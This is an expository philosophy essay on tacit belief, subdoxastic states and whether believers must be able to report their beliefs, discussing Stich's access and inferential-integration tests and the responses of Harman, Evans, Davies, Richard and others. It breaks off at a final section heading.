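# Tacit Belief, Subdoxastic States and Whether a Believer Must Be Able to Report Its Beliefs

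## What a belief is and what it means to report one

In the philosophy of mind, a tacit belief is one that a person holds without storing a separate mental representation of what she believes. A subdoxastic state carries information and helps cause a person's beliefs but is not itself a belief. Philosophers discuss the two together because both bear on whether a person must be able to report a belief in order to hold it.

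Grammar provides a clear example of a subdoxastic state. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) describes a speaker with no grammatical training who has learned from a few examples how to use the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". When she hears a new sentence, she says at once that it is grammatical, but she cannot explain how she could tell. Stich thinks it plausible that some mechanism in her uses stored information about her language to make this judgment, although she cannot state the rules she follows.

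Schwitzgebel (2025) illustrates tacit belief with the case of Cynthia in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*. Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes that there are fewer than 1,000 bottles, although she has never thought about it. If a guest asked her, she would say "of course".

### Belief and three theories of it

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than most people do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), it means roughly the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case, whether or not they have reflected on it. For example, adults believe that they have heads and that the coffee mug is on the desk. In conversation, "I believe that ..." often signals either faith-like conviction or uncertainty, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief*, but the philosophical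 usage implies neither.

Most philosophers today class belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance that somebody takes towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. One person may hope that p, another may fear that p, and a third may believe it. This view connects belief to language, since the content of any belief is the sort of thing a sentence can express, but it leaves open whether the believer herself needs a sentence for that content.

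People keep their beliefs when they aren't thinking about them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Harry believes that plaid ties are hideous. His belief is occurrent on the rare occasions when he is thinking about it, and standing the rest of the time. (Many authors call standing beliefs "dispositional", which invites confusion with dispositionalism, a theory about belief in general.) Almost everything a person believes at any given time is standing. So if a philosopher thinks that believers must be able to report their beliefs, the requirement has to concern what they would say if the matter came up, not what they are thinking now.

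There are three main theories of what it takes to have a belief, and reporting has a different place in each. According to representationalists, to believe that p is, in the standard case, to have a stored representation of p that plays the right role in one's thinking, which includes being ready for use in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what one wants. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought", while other representationalists compare them to maps. On this view, a standing belief becomes occurrent when the mind retrieves the representation from memory. In the version held by William Lycan, author of *Judgement and Justification*, occurrent belief involves a mechanism that stores sentence-like representations and plays them back. A representationalist can treat a spoken report as one more thing that a stored representation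 helps to cause.

Dispositionalism holds that to believe that p is to be disposed to act, and on some versions also to think and feel, like someone who takes p to be true. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with that belief is disposed to say so in suitable circumstances, to look in the fridge when she wants a beer, to feel surprise if she finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. The list could go on indefinitely, and reporting the belief is one disposition among many. Schwitzgebel argues that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. A person who has only some of the dispositions may be neither clearly a believer nor clearly not one. Against this view, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that representationalism explains psychological phenomena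 that dispositionalism does not.

Interpretationism holds that a system has the beliefs that best predict its behaviour and make sense of it as that of a rational agent. Its two best-known advocates are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett observes that we can predict a diver's path to the water from physics, and a jogger's rising pulse from knowing what the circulation is for, but neither method helps much in predicting that a woman named Heddy will board up her windows, stock up on provisions and make certain phone calls. These actions fit a single pattern if we credit her with the belief that a hurricane may be coming, and for Dennett, having the belief is simply fitting such a pattern. Davidson gives speech a larger role. For him, a believer is a being whose utterances an outsider could in principle learn to interpret, by working out at the same time what it means and what it believes.

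An imaginary case in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows how the theories differ. Rudolfo, an alien whose internal makeup is unknown, arrives on Earth, becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and behaves just like his neighbours. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist can say from this behaviour alone that he believes tax returns are normally due on April 15. A representationalist would also require him to have the right kind of internal states, though his behaviour may be good evidence that he does.

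Many philosophers in all three camps are also functionalists, who define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. Functionalists commonly list sincerely asserting that p, in favourable conditions, as a typical effect of believing that p. But a typical effect can fail to occur, and of the views described so far, only Davidson's comes close to making speech a condition of belief.

### What "can report it" may mean

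How strict it is to require that believers be able to report their beliefs depends on what "report" means. The least demanding of several senses requires only that the believer has a language. This condition applies to the creature rather than to each belief, so it does not distinguish a creature's beliefs from its subdoxastic states. An English-speaking adult meets it both for her belief about the beer in her fridge and for the information her visual system uses to judge distance. The condition does exclude infants and all animals without language. Mandelbaum and Ballarini cite Davidson for the view that belief requires language, and add that most current theories are compatible with belief in creatures that have none.

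In the ordinary sense, to report a belief that p is to say that p when someone asks whether p. The believer only has to accept the questioner's words, which is easier than finding the words herself. Stich claims that a normal, cooperative adult who believes that p will generally say so when asked, provided that she is paying attention, understands the language and has no motive to deceive. If she were temporarily paralyzed, she couldn't answer, but she would still have the belief. She would usually still become aware that p on hearing the question, and Stich treats this awareness and the ability to speak up as parts of people's access to their beliefs.

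Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, makes similar allowances. On his account, a failure to report is evidence against belief only when nothing excuses it. Joe has beer in his fridge but may deny it because he is stingy. If the sound of his voice would set off a bomb, his silence is no evidence of what he believes. But if Joe denies having beer and no outside pressure, lie or misunderstanding explains the denial, the natural conclusion is that he does not realise the beer is there.

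A standard intermediate between having a language and assenting when asked is that the believer would assent once somebody had directed her attention to the matter or removed an obstacle. Stich needs something like this for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, if there are any. He allows that a state may be a belief even if some psychological mechanism blocks the usual route from belief to assent. This allowance could easily become too generous, since one can always imagine that a hidden mechanism prevents a speaker from assenting to the rules of her own grammar. Stich therefore asks for evidence that something is actively blocking access. He is much more reluctant to accept a class of beliefs that by their nature nobody could report.

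Directing a person's attention raises a further difficulty, because a question may create a new belief. In experiments that Stich takes from the psychologist E. H. Hess, men looked at two nearly identical photographs of the same face and found one more attractive. Hess had retouched that one to enlarge the pupils, but the men generally could not say what the difference was. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them, and Stich thinks they would then have formed a new belief. By contrast, a woman who is asked for her mother's maiden name while thinking of other things recalls a belief she already had. She and the men who noticed the pupils would all answer correctly, so a correct answer after prompting does not show that the belief existed before the prompt.

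Self-ascription, which means saying "I believe that p", is the most demanding standard. Stich notes that toddlers can assent to p if they believe it but often cannot answer the question "Do you believe that?" This question is about the child's own mind, so to answer it she presumably needs some grasp of what believing is. In normal adults the two abilities go together, which makes them easy to confuse. But a theory that required self-ascription would deny the belief to a small child who says, sincerely and correctly, that the dog is in the garden but cannot say that she believes it.

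### Stored or not, reportable or not

Whether a person can report something and whether her mind stores it separately are different questions, and combining their answers gives four kinds of case. The table follows Schwitzgebel in assuming, for illustration, that the content Cynthia actually stores is "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door".

| | Reportable | Not reportable |
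|---|---|---|
| Content separately stored | Explicit belief: there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door | Subdoxastic state: information about small differences between the images on the two retinas; perhaps also the rules of one's grammar |
| Content not separately stored | Tacit belief: there are fewer than 1,000 bottles in the fridge | Status in dispute: very remote logical consequences of one's beliefs; a chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early |

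The retinal example is clearer than the grammatical one. People judge depth partly from the slight mismatch between what the two eyes receive. They can say that one thing looks nearer than another, but they are not aware of the mismatch and cannot report it. With grammar, it is less certain that the rules belong in the upper row at all. Stich writes as though speakers stored them as rules because this makes the contrast with belief easy to state, but he says in a footnote that he suspects the assumption is false. The rules may merely describe what speakers do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares speakers to a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit complicated equations she does not need to know.

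It is doubtful that the lower right-hand cell contains any beliefs. One example, from Drayson in *The fragmented mind*, comes from formal models of belief, which credit a person with every logical consequence of what she believes. Nobody has the time, deductive power or working memory to work out most of these consequences, so it seems better to call the models idealised than to conclude that people have all those beliefs. The chess program discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia is a harder case. Its strategies almost always lead it to try to get its queen out early, although no line of the program contains that instruction or anything from which it quickly follows. Few philosophers would say that such a program literally believes it should get its queen out early. But a person might have a tendency with the same kind of origin, and a representationalist who counted it as a belief purely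 because of the person's behaviour would be close to giving up representationalism.

The difference between the rows matters mainly to representationalists. A dispositionalist cares about storage only so far as it explains what Cynthia would do, say and feel. Schwitzgebel doubts that existing methods could test which of her many beliefs about the beer she stores.

Tacit beliefs don't threaten the requirement that a believer be able to report its beliefs, because they usually meet it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini even explain tacit belief in terms of assent: a person who had never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States tacitly believed that he was not, in the sense that she would have agreed with that claim if asked. Tacit beliefs instead challenge the idea that a believer must have a stored representation of each thing she believes. Subdoxastic states challenge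 the view that storing information and using it in thought is enough for belief. A philosopher who holds that view must either accept that ordinary people have beliefs about their retinas or find something these states lack. An obvious candidate is the ability to be reported. Stich adds a second, the capacity to combine with almost any other belief to yield new ones.

Drayson distinguishes attributing a content to the whole person from attributing it to a part of her, such as her visual system. Attributing it to a part carries no presumption that the person can introspect the state. Lycan's more liberal account, as Stich describes it, suggests that parts of the perceptual system may have beliefs of their own, for instance about the orientation of the eyeballs. If that is right, a state that the person cannot report might still be a belief held by a part of her, though not by the person as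 a whole.

### "Tacit knowledge" and "implicit belief"

Linguists and philosophers of language often say that speakers have "tacit knowledge" of their grammar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, the term refers to knowledge that people can rarely, if ever, state. This is different from tacit belief as Lycan and other representationalists understood it. In the encyclopedia's example, Ruth can say that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois but cannot say what she knows of the semantics of English. The philosopher Martin Davies lists three ways tacit knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge: the knower cannot bring it to consciousness, it involves concepts that she possesses only tacitly, and it does not connect in inference with her other knowledge. For instance, one rule of English allows a noun phrase to consist of a determiner, an adjective and a noun, as in "the large box", and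 many people who conform to it have never heard of determiners.

This is what Stich calls a subdoxastic state, and the Internet Encyclopedia also ends by calling such states subdoxastic. Cynthia's belief about the 1,000 bottles has none of Davies's three features. She has the concepts, can call the thought to mind and can reason from it. For example, she can conclude that she could not give 1,000 guests a bottle each.

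Thomas Nagel argued in 1969 that an accurate statement of a grammatical rule often strikes a speaker as something she has known all along, much as a patient in psychoanalysis may come to recognise a repressed motive as her own. Where such recognition is possible, he thought, there is good reason to speak of knowledge and belief. Some rules would then meet the intermediate standard of report, which is assent after help. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stich allows that this may work for a few rules but doubts that ordinary speakers could recognise most of those that linguists propose, because they are too abstract and technical.

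"Implicit belief" is an even less reliable term. In the Stanford Encyclopedia it can mean a belief without a stored representation of its content, which makes Cynthia's belief implicit. Drayson calls a mental state implicit if the person cannot articulate its content, and by that definition Cynthia's belief is explicit. Social psychologists typically use "implicit" for attitudes, often racist or sexist ones, that conflict with what a person consciously endorses, and they look for these attitudes with indirect measures such as reaction times. In memory research, someone who doesn't consciously remember a list of word pairs, but learns them faster the second time, is said to have implicit memory of the list.

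## Subdoxastic states and Stich's two tests for belief

Stich thought cognitive psychologists were ignoring the distinction between beliefs and the other states behind a person's judgments, and he coined the term "subdoxastic state" to defend that distinction. Psychologists who modelled perception and language as information processing seldom drew it and rarely gave a reason for leaving it out. Yet people readily agree about which of these states are beliefs. Stich concluded that they are responding to two features, access and inferential integration, which is his term for a belief's capacity to combine with other beliefs.

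Epistemologists had long relied on a similar distinction. People infer many of their beliefs from other beliefs, but this cannot go on for ever, so a person must have some beliefs that she does not infer from others. Philosophers in the tradition of Descartes limited these "non-inferential" beliefs to ones about the believer's own mind, such as the belief that she seems to see a pig. Others also include the belief that there is a pig nearby, which she forms when a pig comes into view. On both views, something in her that is not itself a belief causes the non-inferential belief. Philosophers mostly left psychologists to study these causes, which include the states Stich calls subdoxastic.

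### Three judgments that people cannot explain

One of Stich's three examples is the speaker who can sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones but cannot say how. Speakers do this very consistently, whether or not they have studied grammar. Stich suspects that the mechanism behind their judgments also helps them speak and understand others. To illustrate how stored rules might produce a judgment, he imagines a mechanism that tries to derive a new sentence from the rules and, if it succeeds, causes the speaker to answer that the sentence is grammatical. He considers this wildly implausible as a theory of what really happens, but it is a simple illustration of how stored information could cause a belief while the speaker remains unaware of that information.

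Another example comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception. People normally judge depth from many cues, including perspective, size, texture and the way near objects hide far ones. Julesz showed that they can see depth from binocular disparity alone, the slight mismatch between the images in the two eyes. He filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with random black and white dots, which gave no clue to depth. Subjects saw no depth when both eyes were shown identical copies. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, they saw that section in front of the rest if the shift was towards the nose, and behind it if the shift was towards the ear. They could say which dots looked nearer but couldn't say why.

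The remaining example is Hess's experiment, in which men preferred the photograph with the enlarged pupils, usually without noticing the difference. Stich takes the result as given, citing two articles by Hess in *Scientific American* (1965 and 1975). He needs only a case in which an unnoticed feature of a picture influences a judgment, whatever the feature and however strong its effect, because he is asking how to classify the state that registers the feature.

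### Access, and what may block it

According to Stich's access test, a normal, attentive and cooperative person who believes that p will become aware that p and say so when asked, unless some psychological mechanism prevents this. The states in the grammar and depth cases fail this test. Speakers do not assent to a statement of a grammatical rule in the way they assent to things they believe. Stich remarks that writing a grammar would be much less work if speakers were aware of the rules. In Julesz's experiment, the subjects are aware only of which dots look nearer.

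The exception for blocking allows for repressed beliefs, provided there is evidence that a mechanism is actively blocking access. Martin Davies, who took up Stich's tests in the 1980s, doubts that access alone can distinguish beliefs from subdoxastic states. Skidelsky (2007) reconstructs his reasoning in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*. A theorist who allows unconscious beliefs must explain how they differ from subdoxastic states. She may say that the beliefs would be accessible if nothing blocked them, but she could say the same of the rules of grammar. If she tightens the condition to exclude those rules, she will probably have to appeal to something other than access.

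This worry seems justified given what evidence of blocking would look like. Suppose an analyst claims that a patient has a repressed belief that her brother wronged her. The analyst might point out that she avoids him, invents excuses for doing so and draws conclusions that make sense only if she has this belief. But this is evidence that the state interacts with her other beliefs and with her desires. The analyst would be identifying the state as a belief mainly by its inferential integration rather than by access.

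Skidelsky suggests that a defender of the access test could instead keep unconscious beliefs out of psychological theory. Unconscious information processing has a place in well-established theories of language and vision, but it is doubtful that unconscious belief has a comparable place in any established theory. Psychoanalysts may not use "belief" in the same sense as philosophers of mind. However, she agrees with Davies that a theorist who accepts unconscious beliefs will need another criterion to separate them from subdoxastic states.

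One of Davies's two further objections to the access test uses an observation of Fodor's about inference. A person may conclude that the match is off because she believes it is raining and that if it is raining the match is off. She can give both premises as her reasons but may be unable to state modus ponens, the general rule of inference she is following. Her commitment to this rule is unconscious, but Davies doesn't think it looks subdoxastic. Skidelsky replies that access is meant to sort states, not the processes that operate on them. The processes involved in language need representations to work on, and a speaker's lack of access to those representations can still distinguish them from her beliefs.

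For his other objection, he imagines a subdoxastic state whose content regularly affects conscious experience, perhaps by causing a twinge. The twinge would be conscious but still not a candidate for belief. Skidelsky points out that experiences in general are not beliefs, since people often disbelieve what they seem to see in an optical illusion. One could add that a twinge gives the person no access in Stich's sense, which requires awareness of the state's content. Davies answers that access to content already means more than consciousness in the ordinary sense. In his view, a content is accessible only if the person can think thoughts with that content, which requires having the relevant concepts.

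The pupil case is hard for the access test for a different reason. Some of Hess's subjects, if asked about the pupils, would look at the photographs again and answer correctly. A woman asked for her mother's maiden name would also answer correctly. Stich holds that only the woman had the belief beforehand, but the access test doesn't distinguish the two cases. Taking the photographs away before asking would prevent the men from looking again, but they might still answer correctly by forming a belief on the spot from stored information. Stich admits that people are less inclined to deny belief here than in his other two examples. He appeals to inference to explain why they deny it at all.

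### Inferential integration

Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous". With suitable additional beliefs, almost any belief can help lead a person to almost any other, so a very large number of inferential routes potentially connect each belief to the others. For example, someone who believes that p and comes to believe that if p then q may well infer that q. Stich does not claim that people draw every valid inference open to them, or only valid ones. He also allows that there may be some beliefs that nobody could acquire by inference.

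His main illustration supposes that speakers store the rules of their grammar. Suppose your language system stores a rule r, and you come to believe that if r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will not infer that Chomsky is seriously mistaken merely because your language system stores r. But a linguist who believes both r and the conditional is likely to draw this conclusion at once, even if r is false. Her language system may also store r, but she can reason from r because she believes it. Similarly, if she believes that no rule of a certain type has some characteristic, and then comes to believe in a rule of that type that has it, she can infer that her generalisation is false. Merely storing the rule would not lead her to this conclusion.

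Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, give a similar example. English speakers accept "He is stupid and a liar" but not "He is a liar and John". Suppose that this is because they store a rule about noun phrases, and that a wealthy theorist convinces one speaker that she will receive a million dollars if noun phrases obey that rule. The stored rule and her new belief look like the premises of a modus ponens, but she does not come to expect the money. Johnson and Lepore also cite Stich's earlier observation that most people feel no conflict when they consciously believe something that plainly contradicts their stored grammatical information.

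The retinal example shows that a subdoxastic state can have few inferential routes into it as well as few out of it. Stich supposes that, at some stage in Julesz's experiment, a state in the subject represents that a dot is five seconds of arc further towards the nose on the left retina than the matching dot is on the right. This state can lead directly only to beliefs about how near things look, and perhaps to a few others about the visual field. A belief with the same content could lead to almost any other belief. The subject could also acquire that belief in many ways: from someone she trusts, by reading an instrument, or by inference from any belief that p together with the belief that if p, then the dot is displaced. Stich thinks that probably no belief could lead her by inference to the subdoxastic state.

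This contrast lets Stich explain the pupil case. Suppose one of Hess's subjects notices that the earlobes are also much larger in the retouched photograph. If he believed that the pupils were larger, he might conclude that several features of the face had grown. But if he has only the state that registers the pupils, he is unlikely to draw this conclusion. He could draw it if the state first gave rise to a belief about the pupils, but he would then be reasoning from that belief.

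### Harman's argument that retinal stimulations are beliefs

Gilbert Harman's book *Thought* (1973) contains an argument that would abolish the distinction. As Stich reconstructs it, the argument has two premises:

1. The process that leads from retinal stimulation to beliefs about one's surroundings is inference from start to finish.
2. Inference is a relation only among beliefs.
3. Therefore retinal stimulations, and the states a perceiver infers from them, are beliefs.

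To support his first premise, Harman notes that a perceiver works out how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces and texture gradients. These cues make her conclusion reasonable, so it is natural to say that she infers it. We also naturally describe computers as making inferences, and psychologists regard the perceiver as something like a computer. Descartes could have accepted this, but he would have taken the premises to be beliefs about how things look. Harman objects that how things look is already partly the result of inference. He finds no more basic level of visual experience where the inference could start, so he traces it back to the stimulation of the retina. He then applies his second premise. The perceiver uses the stimulations as one uses beliefs in inference, which is some reason to say that she believes them.

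Stich largely accepts the first premise, though not because this use of "inference" sounds natural. He thinks the premise is true only if the processes behind perception resemble ordinary reasoning in fundamental ways, which is an empirical question. In 1978 he thought models of perception and problem solving made the resemblance plausible, but that psychologists did not yet understand either process well enough to be sure.

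Stich rejects the second premise. He concludes that if inference extends deep into perception, states other than beliefs can take part in it. Harman could keep the premise by calling all these states beliefs, so the disagreement may seem to be only about words. Stich replies that the states people ordinarily call beliefs would still differ psychologically from the others. If Harman's usage prevailed, psychologists would need a new word for the states that are accessible and inferentially integrated.

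Harman's own discussion supports this reply. If a retinal stimulation is a belief, it should be possible to say what the person believes. Harman concedes that a typical perceiver knows nothing about her retinal nerve, so she presumably doesn't believe that her retina is being stimulated in a certain way. He suggests instead that the stimulations are non-linguistic representations whose content may be impossible to put into words. Stich thinks their content can be stated. For example, the state in Julesz's subject represents that a dot is displaced by a certain amount. According to Stich, the subject has no access to this information and can hardly reason from it, so it sounds wrong to say that she believes it, and any other sentence Harman proposed would sound wrong for the same reason.

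### The rat and the poisoned food

The philosopher Gareth Evans developed a similar idea in 1981 but gave desires a larger role. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, retells his main example. A rat that has been sick after eating a certain food may avoid it from then on, and people may casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. A man who believes a substance is poisonous may also avoid it, but he may instead keep it from his family, or give it to them if he wants them dead. He may take a little more each day to build up resistance, a large dose to kill himself, or a small one to get out of an obligation. His belief can serve indefinitely many projects, and what he does depends on what else he believes and wants. The rat has only the desire to avoid distress, and its supposed belief only leads it to leave the food alone.

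Wright concludes that ascribing the belief to the rat adds nothing to saying that the food once made the rat ill and that the rat now avoids it. He thinks people would begin to have a reason to explain the rat's behaviour by beliefs and desires if it moved the food to the place where an aggressor usually fed, stopped its young from eating it and put some in the experimenter's tea. This imaginary rat does all this without saying anything, so if Evans's standard is right, an animal that cannot report its beliefs could still have them. A standard that requires assent would exclude the rat however cleverly it behaved.

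Evans argued against the claim that speakers believe the basic principles of a theory of meaning for their language. The axioms of such a theory give the meanings of words, and theorems derived from them give the meanings of whole sentences. A speaker who knows what a sentence means can use this knowledge to agree, to lie or to keep quiet, depending on what she wants. She can use her supposed knowledge of an axiom only to help her form beliefs about what sentences mean. Wright asks what desire explains this use, and what she would do with the knowledge if her desires were different. He can find no answer, and considers her case even worse than the rat's, since one can at least imagine the rat's behaviour becoming richer.

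### What a state may be if it is not a belief

Someone who denies that speakers believe the axioms can still hold that the axioms describe something in them. Evans used the term "tacit knowledge" for dispositions that he thought speakers had, and he explained it with a small imaginary language. The language has ten names and ten predicates, and each of its 100 sentences joins one name to one predicate. One theory has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. A rival theory has 21 axioms: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one stating that a sentence is true if and only if the thing named satisfies the predicate. The two theories assign each sentence the same meaning.

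On Evans's definition, as Wright sets it out, a speaker tacitly knows that the name *a* refers to John if and only if she has a certain disposition. For example, if she tacitly knows that a predicate applies to exactly the things that are bald, and she hears someone combine it with *a*, she will judge that the utterance is true if and only if John is bald. The same holds for every other predicate she understands. Evans defines tacit knowledge of a predicate in a matching way. By "disposition" he means both the pattern these judgments form and an underlying state that causes them.

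The two theories now make different predictions. If the 100-axiom theory is right, the speaker has 100 separate states. If the 21-axiom theory is right, she has one for each of the twenty words, and each of these states helps to explain her understanding of ten sentences. An investigator could check whether people learning the language understand new sentences made of familiar words. He could also study speakers who lose part of the language through brain damage. If the 21-axiom theory is right, a speaker who loses one sentence should tend to lose the others that share a word with it. Johnson and Lepore present these proposals as a response to W. V. Quine, who asked what could justify saying that one grammar guides a speaker when infinitely many others generate the same sentences with the same meanings.

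Wright finds this account of tacit knowledge unsatisfactory. The evidence about learning and loss might favour the 21-axiom theory, but one could also explain it by keeping the 100-axiom theory and adding claims about which physical states cause which abilities. He also asks why 21 axioms should correspond to only twenty states. Johnson and Lepore report that he also considers the definitions circular, because Evans explains understanding a name in terms of understanding predicates, and understanding a predicate in terms of understanding names. These objections apply to Evans's account of what speakers have in place of beliefs about the axioms, but not to his argument from the rat, which Wright suspects is decisive.

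### Why access and integration might go together

Stich ends his paper by asking whether accessible states are also inferentially integrated by accident or because a single underlying mechanism accounts for both features. He suspects it is not an accident but offers no argument. In asking this, he assumes that the two features coincide. Declan Smithies, a later defender of the access test, disputes that assumption with cases in which a state has one feature without the other.

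Davies proposes that concepts explain both. He starts from Evans's generality constraint, the principle that anyone who can think that *a* is F must have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is G, for any property G of which she has a conception. For example, someone who can think that Rome is old and that Paris is crowded can also think that Rome is crowded. According to Evans, this is because having a thought involves exercising separate abilities, one for each concept in it, which the thinker can recombine.

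A person's beliefs and subdoxastic states taken together do not satisfy this constraint. In Davies's illustration, which Skidelsky quotes, someone thinks that *a* is F while one of her subdoxastic states has the content that *b* is G. She may lack the concept of being G, in which case she cannot think that *a* is G. The system that processes information about *b* may have no information about *a*, in which case none of her subdoxastic states can have the content that *a* is G either. The states within one processing system might happen to satisfy the constraint among themselves, but they don't need to satisfy it to have that kind of content, whereas a person cannot have a belief without having the concepts that make up its content.

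If Davies is right, the two tests should agree because a person needs the concepts involved in p to pass either one. To become aware that p, she must be able to think that p, which requires those concepts. She also needs them to reason from p, because an inference depends on the elements that its premises and conclusion share. This seems to explain the retinal case well, since most people have no concept of binocular disparity.

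However, it works less well for the pupils. Hess's subjects had the concepts of a pupil and of one thing's being larger than another, so they could have thought that the pupils were larger. Likewise, a linguist has every concept she needs to think that r, but her language system's storing r does not by itself let her reason from it. Davies can reply that what matters is whether being in the state involves exercising the person's concepts, and that in these cases it does not. But he would need evidence that the concepts are not being exercised, and the most obvious evidence is that the person has no access to the state and cannot reason from it. If he relied on that evidence, he would be using the two tests to identify the feature that is supposed to explain them.

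Skidelsky also concludes that concepts don't provide a principled distinction, at least by Davies's standards. She doesn't recommend attacking the generality constraint, because it is hard to say what having a concept is without something like it. She accepts that there is an intuitive difference between the two kinds of state, but suggests that cognitive scientists may need a different distinction to capture it.

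### Whether the distinction matters to linguistics

Noam Chomsky's approach to language makes it much less urgent to decide which states are beliefs. According to Skidelsky, Chomsky holds that speakers cannot become conscious of the states involved in their grammar, even in principle. They cannot report these states, are usually wrong when they try, and don't recognise a correct description when they hear one. Chomsky believes in these states because theories that include them explain the facts better than theories that don't. For instance, English speakers will not take "He thinks Bill is a nice guy" to mean that Bill thinks well of himself, but in "The woman he married thinks Bill is a nice guy", they can take "he" to be Bill. Chomsky explains the difference with principles that speakers use unconsciously.

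Grammatical principles can help explain how speakers comprehend their language whether or not those principles are beliefs. Chomsky introduced a technical verb, "cognize", for the relation between speakers and their grammar. Johnson and Lepore suggest adopting it if "know" seems inappropriate, and they ask what anyone gains by insisting that the states are beliefs. Stich's own account already treats the states as representing facts about the language and causing comprehension, and a linguist could accept this without calling them beliefs.

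Linguists still have to show that the states are psychological. Some critics object that, by the same reasoning, one could credit people with tacit knowledge of digestion. A healthy person can't explain how her stomach distinguishes digestible food from indigestible food, just as she can't explain how she recognises a grammatical sentence. Johnson and Lepore reply that, according to the best theory of language, a representation of the rules helps cause what speakers do, whereas a theory of digestion can do without such a representation. It can also do without the belief-like states that speakers end up with about their language, such as taking "Sta nevicando" to mean that it is snowing.

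The distinction still matters for some philosophical accounts of language. According to Johnson and Lepore, Michael Dummett believed that a theory of meaning must explain how using language is a rational activity. That would be difficult if most of what underlies linguistic competence were subdoxastic, because a person cannot take as her reason something she cannot think about. Waights Hickman therefore argues instead, in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, that speakers' competence consists in rationally accessible knowledge of semantic facts and principles.

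### Whether a matter of degree can draw a line

Inferential integration comes in degrees. Stich describes subdoxastic states as "largely" isolated and allows that stored grammatical information has some inferential links to beliefs. His account of representation is also graded. He takes the claim that a state represents that p to mean that it resembles the belief that p in its causes, its role in inference or its other effects, and he sets no minimum degree of resemblance. Ordinary beliefs also differ in how many inferential connections they have, and people often fail to combine two of their beliefs in an inference.

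Counting uses would therefore be a poor test. John Campbell raised this problem for Evans, noting that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, seems to serve few projects. Wright answers that what matters is whether a person would use her knowledge differently if her other beliefs and desires changed. Someone who knows the plot might tell it truthfully to a friend, lie about it to an examiner, or say nothing so as not to spoil the ending. She may never do more than one of these things, but her knowledge is available for all of them.

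Mark Richard, in work from 1994 that Skidelsky discusses, argues that no reading of "inferential promiscuity" separates beliefs from subdoxastic states. He first argues that two beliefs can fail to combine because of the way they represent their subject. Someone may believe that there will be trouble if Twain is asleep, and also believe that Clemens is asleep, without expecting trouble, because she does not know that Twain is Clemens. Subdoxastic states may represent things in a different format from beliefs, and this might also explain why they fail to combine with beliefs.

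The two cases differ in how one could repair the failure. If somebody tells her that Twain is Clemens, she can use the beliefs she already has to conclude that there will be trouble. If somebody tells a speaker that her language system stores r, and that r is therefore a rule of her language, she can infer that Chomsky is mistaken. But the stored rule still contributes nothing to this inference, because she draws it from what she has just been told and would draw it even if her informant were wrong and her language system stored no such rule.

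Richard also considers inference as a causal process. If a subdoxastic state leads to a belief that leads to many others, one can treat the whole chain as a single pattern of inference from the subdoxastic state. By this standard, even the retinal state is promiscuous. But it leads to other beliefs only through a belief about how near something looks, so the person can reason only from that belief. She could draw the same conclusions if she had formed the belief for some other reason. Richard's challenge is to give a non-arbitrary reason why such chains shouldn't count. One answer is that the retinal state's content, that a dot is displaced by a certain amount, plays no part in the later steps.

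His last suggestion concerns general rules of inference. Imagine that hearing a sentence with a particular syntactic structure always causes a person to believe that Finland has invaded Canada. One might say that one of her internal states represents the conditional "if someone utters a sentence with this structure, then Finland has invaded Canada", and that she applies modus ponens to it and to the subdoxastic state that registers the structure. If so, a rule as general as modus ponens can operate on subdoxastic states. But one fixed connection is weak evidence that she is following a general rule. The evidence would be stronger if she could learn any new conditional about that structure, such as "if someone utters a sentence with this structure, then I have won a prize", and immediately draw the right conclusion. The speaker in Johnson and Lepore's example cannot do this with her stored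 rule, even if offered a million dollars.

This suggests a more useful test than counting connections. We can give a person a new conditional belief and see whether she can use the state as a premise. A linguist's belief that r passes easily, while the state that registers retinal displacement fails. Hess's subjects would also fail if someone promised them a prize for choosing the photograph with the larger pupils and they still had not noticed the difference. Some cases will be borderline, such as a belief that its owner uses at work and forgets at home, and the test gives no exact point at which such a state stops being a belief. But many useful distinctions have the same limitation, and none of Stich's three examples is close to borderline.

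## Tacit belief and the problem of unlimited beliefs

Subdoxastic states carry information that the person does not believe. Tacit beliefs raise the opposite problem, because people seem to believe far more than they could store. If Cynthia believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles of beer in her fridge, she also seems to believe that there are fewer than 101, fewer than 102, and so on without end. She would agree with any of these claims if asked, would be surprised to find it false, and relies on it when she acts. Her brain is finite, so it cannot hold a separate representation of each belief.

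Dispositionalists can accept this easily, since one set of dispositions can fit any number of descriptions. Representationalists have more to explain, especially if they hold the strict view that Schwitzgebel criticises in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, which he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism and associates with Fodor and Mandelbaum. On this version, someone who believes that p has, in the standard case, a representation with exactly that content in her mind. Apart from brief or rare exceptions, the representation is either there or not. Rational actions and inferences come from particular stored beliefs and desires, rather than from others with similar contents. So there has to be a fact about which of Cynthia's many beliefs about beer she stores.

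### A billion beliefs about one fridge

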